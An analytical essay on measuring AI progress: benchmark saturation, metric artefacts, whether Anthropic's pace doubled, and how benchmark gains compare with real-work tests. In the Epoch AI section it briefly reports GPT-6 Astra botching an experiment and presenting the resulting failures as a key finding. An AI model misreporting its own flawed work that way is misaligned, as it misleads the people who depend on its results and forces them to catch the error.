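Suppose the best model gains 5 ECI points every four months, without ever speeding up or slowing down. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, its scores would look like this:

| Month | ECI | Predicted score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 5% | |
| 4 | 135 | 12% | 7 points |
| 8 | 140 | 27% | 15 points |
| 12 | 145 | 50% | 23 points |
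| 16 | 150 | 73% | 23 points |
| 20 | 155 | 88% | 15 points |
| 24 | 160 | 95% | 7 points |
| 28 | 165 | 98% | 3 points |

Someone who followed only the scores would report that progress tripled during the first year and collapsed during the third.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose through about the same range in 14 months instead of 28. Models may have been improving faster than in the table, or the benchmark may have a steeper slope because its problems are closer together in difficulty. A tester can't tell which from this benchmark's scores alone. The same is true when several benchmarks saturate in quick succession, unless the tester knows their slopes and how their difficulties compare.

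Equal steps on the ECI scale represent equal gains in capability only if scores on real benchmarks follow the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, so a slight bend in a long ECI trend is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

The rule for scoring a task can also create a jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring had produced many of the sudden gains in ability reported as models grow. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

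That improvement is real and rapid for someone who needs the whole answer, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The choice of measure can also hide a gain, as pass@4 did when extra reasoning made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent. A tester who has saved every trial can calculate several measures and check whether the jump appears in all of them.

### Changes that look like acceleration

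METR's estimated doubling time fell when it revised its tasks in January 2026, mainly because the tasks changed rather than because progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, called the faster estimates the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. To detect an acceleration, a tester has to compare an earlier and a later period on the same set of tasks.

More frequent releases can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer's research advances by 15 ECI points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average 7.5 points behind its research. If it switches to a release every two months, the average lag shrinks to 1.25 points. The public trend gains about 6 extra points during the switch, although the research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a line between successive record-setting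 models to get a value for every day.

An average can also speed up when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from AI companies' revenue. Total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share increased, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. Similarly, the best score across all developers can start rising faster when a developer that was already improving faster takes the lead.

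Sometimes the trend really changes, for instance because of a new kind of model. In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML) and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On the first three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason before answering and one for those that don't. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line was best.

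This is good evidence of an acceleration in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. The study couldn't determine the shape of the acceleration, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines. They would give very different forecasts for 2028.

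Automatic tests for acceleration give many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a test that finds the date at which the trend bends most and raises an alarm if the slope after that date is at least twice the slope before it. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a true doubling within two or three months. But when the simulated progress had not accelerated, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average.

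If we think there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to 40%, even if the test never missed a real doubling. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On real data, the test put the bend around April 2024. The slope after the bend was 1.95 times the slope before it, just under the test's threshold.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

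For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

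The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Source of the range | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

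The confidence interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up if METR's main analysis is sound. The range in the third row doesn't depend on that assumption and extends down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. A fair summary is "probably between one and a half and three times as fast as before", which is less exact than the news coverage. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its summary didn't limit this to well-specified tasks.

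METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it relied on the removed evidence. Its judgement deserves weight, but outsiders can check only the part based on AECI.

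### One jump or a steeper line

The main rival reading of the AECI chart is that Anthropic made one large advance and then continued at its old pace. In 2026 it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year, and compare a doubled pace with a single jump of 15 points in the fifth month:

| Months since October 2025 | Gain if the pace doubled | Gain if there was one jump |
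|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 26 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 24 | 60 | 45 |

Both patterns produce the same total gain after a year, and a straight line through a few noisy points could fit either. But the forecast for the following year would be 30 points under one and 15 under the other.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores keep rising steeply after Mythos. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is the right kind of evidence, since checking whether the slope has changed requires models from after the jump, but outsiders can't test these models.

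dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found a third pattern that fits well. It has a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, changed the figure to 1.69. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, and suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

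The trend also depends on which models are included. In one of dprkay's charts, which leaves out Mythos, models gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos, which would make their recent slope a poor predictor of future progress. The error bars are also large enough that dprkay doesn't rule out a single straight line for the whole period.

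Sources also disagree about the cause. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors influenced the start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments, offers another explanation. The best ECI score across all developers began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but this was almost entirely due to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025.

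On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, and Anthropic was later to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning. That might also help explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers, whose pace had already risen during the earlier period. The pace still doubled under this explanation, but the forecast changes. If AI assistance caused the doubling, better models could bring further acceleration, but if it was a delayed effect of one method, the faster pace may continue without increasing, or may fade as the method stops producing gains.

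METR's later report on OpenAI raised a similar question. It examined a sharp improvement, starting around March 2026, in how well OpenAI's models predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes most of the improvement to catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released at that time as two years of research coming together. If so, the steep stretch reflects progress that accumulated over a longer period, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have included it among the explanations to test.

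Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling in AECI would require Anthropic's researchers to work about 10 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. Progress depends on training compute as well as methods, and AI assistance doesn't increase compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for the easiest ideas running out first.

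Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because her figure is very uncertain and METR's 2025 trial found that developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their work. If the true speed-up in labour is much smaller than 10, either AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks or the acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

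The last two rows of the table suggest that more data should distinguish a jump from a steeper trend within a year or so, provided that the index still works. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and near the ceiling a single question can change a model's score by several points. Anthropic would need to add harder benchmarks before the current ones saturate, and run enough of its older models on the new ones to keep the older and newer results comparable.

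## Checking benchmark gains against real work

METR's time horizons and the ECI mostly use tasks that come with complete instructions and that a program can grade. Fast progress on such tasks could mean that models are getting better at most computer work, or mainly at the part that benchmarks can test.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that testers choose tasks with a clear end and an answer that software can check because they want to score every new model quickly. The essay's main example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic tasks in many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that, but the essay argues that the benchmark also leaves out much of what makes real jobs hard.

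Developers' training methods also favour tasks where success is clearly defined and quick to check. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems. This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

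Real work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a client disliked last time. Benchmark makers either add this information to the instructions or pick tasks that don't need it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect models that make progress on all three to be more useful in practice, but they don't think high scores would mean that models could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

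Suppose a project succeeds only if a model correctly decides what to build and then builds it correctly. If the model decides correctly 20% of the time and builds correctly 70% of the time, and the two are independent, it completes 14% of projects. If it built correctly 95% of the time, it would gain 25 points on a coding benchmark but still complete only 19% of projects. If a later model also decided correctly 60% of the time, it would complete 57%. Gains on clean tasks can therefore have little visible effect on real work until the model improves at the other skills the work requires, and a large effect after that.

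### Building a test from finished work

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho proposes taking tasks that people regularly do at work, testing models on them, and repeating the tests as models improve. He tried this in February 2026 with three tasks from his own organisation: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from survey data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and none of the results was good enough to use. But he had picked tasks that he expected to be hard, and he judged the results himself, so they are weak evidence of how much of his job a model could do.

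A more informative test would draw tasks at random from everything a team finished in the past three months. For each task, the tester would save the files and messages that the worker had at the start and remove the finished product. Contamination is still possible if the product is on the web. In Ho's writing task, for example, Claude had to write an article that Ho had already published.

The people who normally approve the work should write down their standard before they see any model's output. The standard could be a list of requirements plus one practical question, such as whether they would publish the result after ten minutes of corrections. If they set it later, they can easily forgive a missing chart in an otherwise impressive report, or add a requirement that only the human version happened to meet.

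Graders should see human and AI work mixed together, without names. Their grades on the human work show how strict they are. In METR's study, for example, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code changes. Since style can reveal the author, the tester can also ask graders to guess who did each piece. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't really blind, and the tester should report that.

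When a new model comes out, the tester runs it on the old tasks and some fresh ones. Graders' standards can drift over the months, so each round should include a few outputs from earlier rounds for them to grade again.

### Models at work for Epoch AI

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's trial into a repeated test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

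In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders compared the models' results with the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. This figure may overstate how much of the work they could do, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone still has to find a mistake like that, which may take as long as doing the experiment.

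*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use models as graders.

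A 17-point gap is large, but it comes from very few tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points, so the lead would be only just significant.

Models can tie on an index and differ at work partly because the index averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the ECI scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Overall, Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer whose work is mostly programming would learn more from the software engineering scores than from the overall index.

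A different sample of work can produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, even though it did badly in software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Neither this benchmark nor Epoch AI's test represents office work in general, and Epoch AI's is best read as evidence about the kind of work Epoch AI does.

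The best score rose 17 points between the two rounds, which were about a month apart. The Claude models improved by that much, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Comparing the rounds is reliable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same, and Epoch AI does change its tasks. It dropped one that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Keeping it as a twelfth task with a score of 100% would have raised an average of 65% to 68%. A series that keeps removing the tasks that models master will understate progress, so its reports should also give the number of tasks removed.

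### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

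These were real assignments, including any confusion or missing context, and there were far more of them than Epoch AI's staff could grade by hand. But they weren't a random sample. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and those choices affect the average success rate. If half the tasks were checks on training runs and half were inference coding, the success rates above would average 52%. If only a quarter were checks and the rest were inference coding, the same agents would average 38.5%.

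Researchers probably gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement between March and October. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to do themselves, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a random sample of the March tasks and running later agents on them.

"Without help" is also a demanding standard, because an agent that needed one correction in a three-hour job counts as a failure here even if it saved the researcher most of an afternoon. An unaided success may still have been expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest use at $23,000.

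### METR's tasks that need judgement

In its November update, METR added open-ended tasks to the longer ones. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

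The title of Kinniment and colleagues' update describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly. These results show that models are weak at designing evaluations now, which does not contradict the title. Counting useful designs scores each one as pass or fail, so it can't show whether the proposals are getting closer to useful. Scoring each design on several requirements, as Epoch AI does with its tasks, would show progress earlier. METR could also have its researchers grade human designs in the same batch as the models' designs, since most human proposals for a new evaluation may not be useful either.

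### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict both *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, and extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam compares time horizons, the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. Horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

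Naam again used ECI scores to estimate the horizon of the best models on September 1, and got 26.7 hours. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam argues that forecasters had to work without real-world data and should change their minds now that some exists. Naam doesn't accuse them of bad faith, and credits METR with understanding that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks.

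The 12-minute figure is for 80% success, which explains most of its difference from the finding that agents complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. Under METR's formula, a curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2 hours 50 minutes (the geometric middle of OpenAI's range) has a slope, β, of about 0.58 and reaches 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is reportedly about 40 hours, or a working week. The gap at the 50% level is therefore about 19-fold instead of 33-fold, which is still very large.

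An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, for example because the request was contradictory or a machine was down. Critics have raised this objection to Naam's comparison. The model from the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, a β of 0.8 and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, its overall success rate can't exceed 85%. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks, so its 80% horizon falls to just under 4 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to 77 minutes. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but they are common in a company's daily work. Naam is right that they are part of real work, but a person would fail them too.

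The two measurements may also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a task. If the company data gives times for researchers who know their own code, an outsider might need three times as long, and a 19-fold gap would shrink to about sixfold. A fair comparison would time both kinds of people on the same sample of internal tasks.

Naam infers the horizons on the benchmark side from the ECI, which critics have also questioned, rather than measuring them. The inference seems reasonable for the ratio of 33. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, and with a β of 0.8 an 80% horizon of that length corresponds to a 50% horizon of 37 hours, close to the working week METR reportedly found in November. The figure of 26.7 hours is much more doubtful, because by the same calculation it corresponds to a 50% horizon of 151 hours, nearly four times METR's finding. The ratios of 133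 and 177 are therefore mainly evidence against that extrapolation, and weaker evidence against METR's measurements.

A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that Naam examined. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, and METR had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Epoch AI's staff tasks give the objection some support, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on them than an OpenAI model with about the same ECI. But that lead, on only a few tasks, is no reason to think that Anthropic's agents avoid the problem, and Fable 5.2 also failed to meet the employee standard on every task.

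The gap remains even after accounting for these points. The companies' figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon of a working week does not mean a model will finish even half of the week-long tasks that employees give it.

### Lower success and slower improvement

Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which matters more for forecasts than the first claim. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people often confuse models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

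Tests of realistic work do show low scores that are rising.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, real freelance projects | 2.5% (best agent at the index's release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Harvey LAB, legal tasks for agents | 0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | about 16% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

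The Remote Labor Index is probably the strongest test of quality among these. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and that an agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, where results are hard to check automatically. But each project comes with a finished brief, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can find out what the client wants. The legal comparison is weaker, because Todd appears to take the two scores from different versions of the benchmark.

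Todd also cites LMCA, a collection of more than 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. It compares the scores models give each argument with the scores experts give. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. This is useful evidence that models are improving at a task on which METR found them weaker than people. But judging a finished argument is much tidier than coming up with one, and agreement with experts can't show whether a model has become better than they are. Todd's figures on book sales and spending on legal AI show that people are using models more, which could happen without much improvement in quality.

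OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about speed. Between March and October, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85. Under METR's formula, this means the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.85^(1/β). If β is 0.8, the horizon grew 3.7-fold in seven months, doubling every 3.7 months. If β is 0.58, as estimated above, it doubled every 2.7 months. METR's benchmark horizon has reportedly been doubling about every 3.6 months, so on this evidence OpenAI's internal horizon was much shorter than METR's but grew about as fast or faster.

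This calculation assumes that β stayed the same and that researchers delegated similar tasks in both months, and both assumptions may be false. Naam's comparison covers only four months and uses the 80% horizon, which is sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. If agents actually succeeded on 83% of 12-minute tasks instead of 80%, the 80% horizon would be 17 minutes rather than 12. The available figures don't rule out that growth was fast before June and slow afterwards, but they are weak evidence for a lasting slowdown.

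A similar gap appeared earlier in METR's horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites. Epoch AI's February essay notes that these were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but both were doubling about twice a year. When two horizons double at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer one by a fixed time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks, which is close to Todd's estimate.

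If real-work horizons doubled only every 7.2 months, the ratio would grow from 33 to about 105 within a year. The ratio is a better measure of the gap than the difference in hours, which would grow even if real-work horizons doubled as fast as benchmark horizons. Four months of estimates can't reliably separate these two cases, but another year of company data could, if OpenAI and Google publish success rates by task length and type and keep some of the tasks the same.
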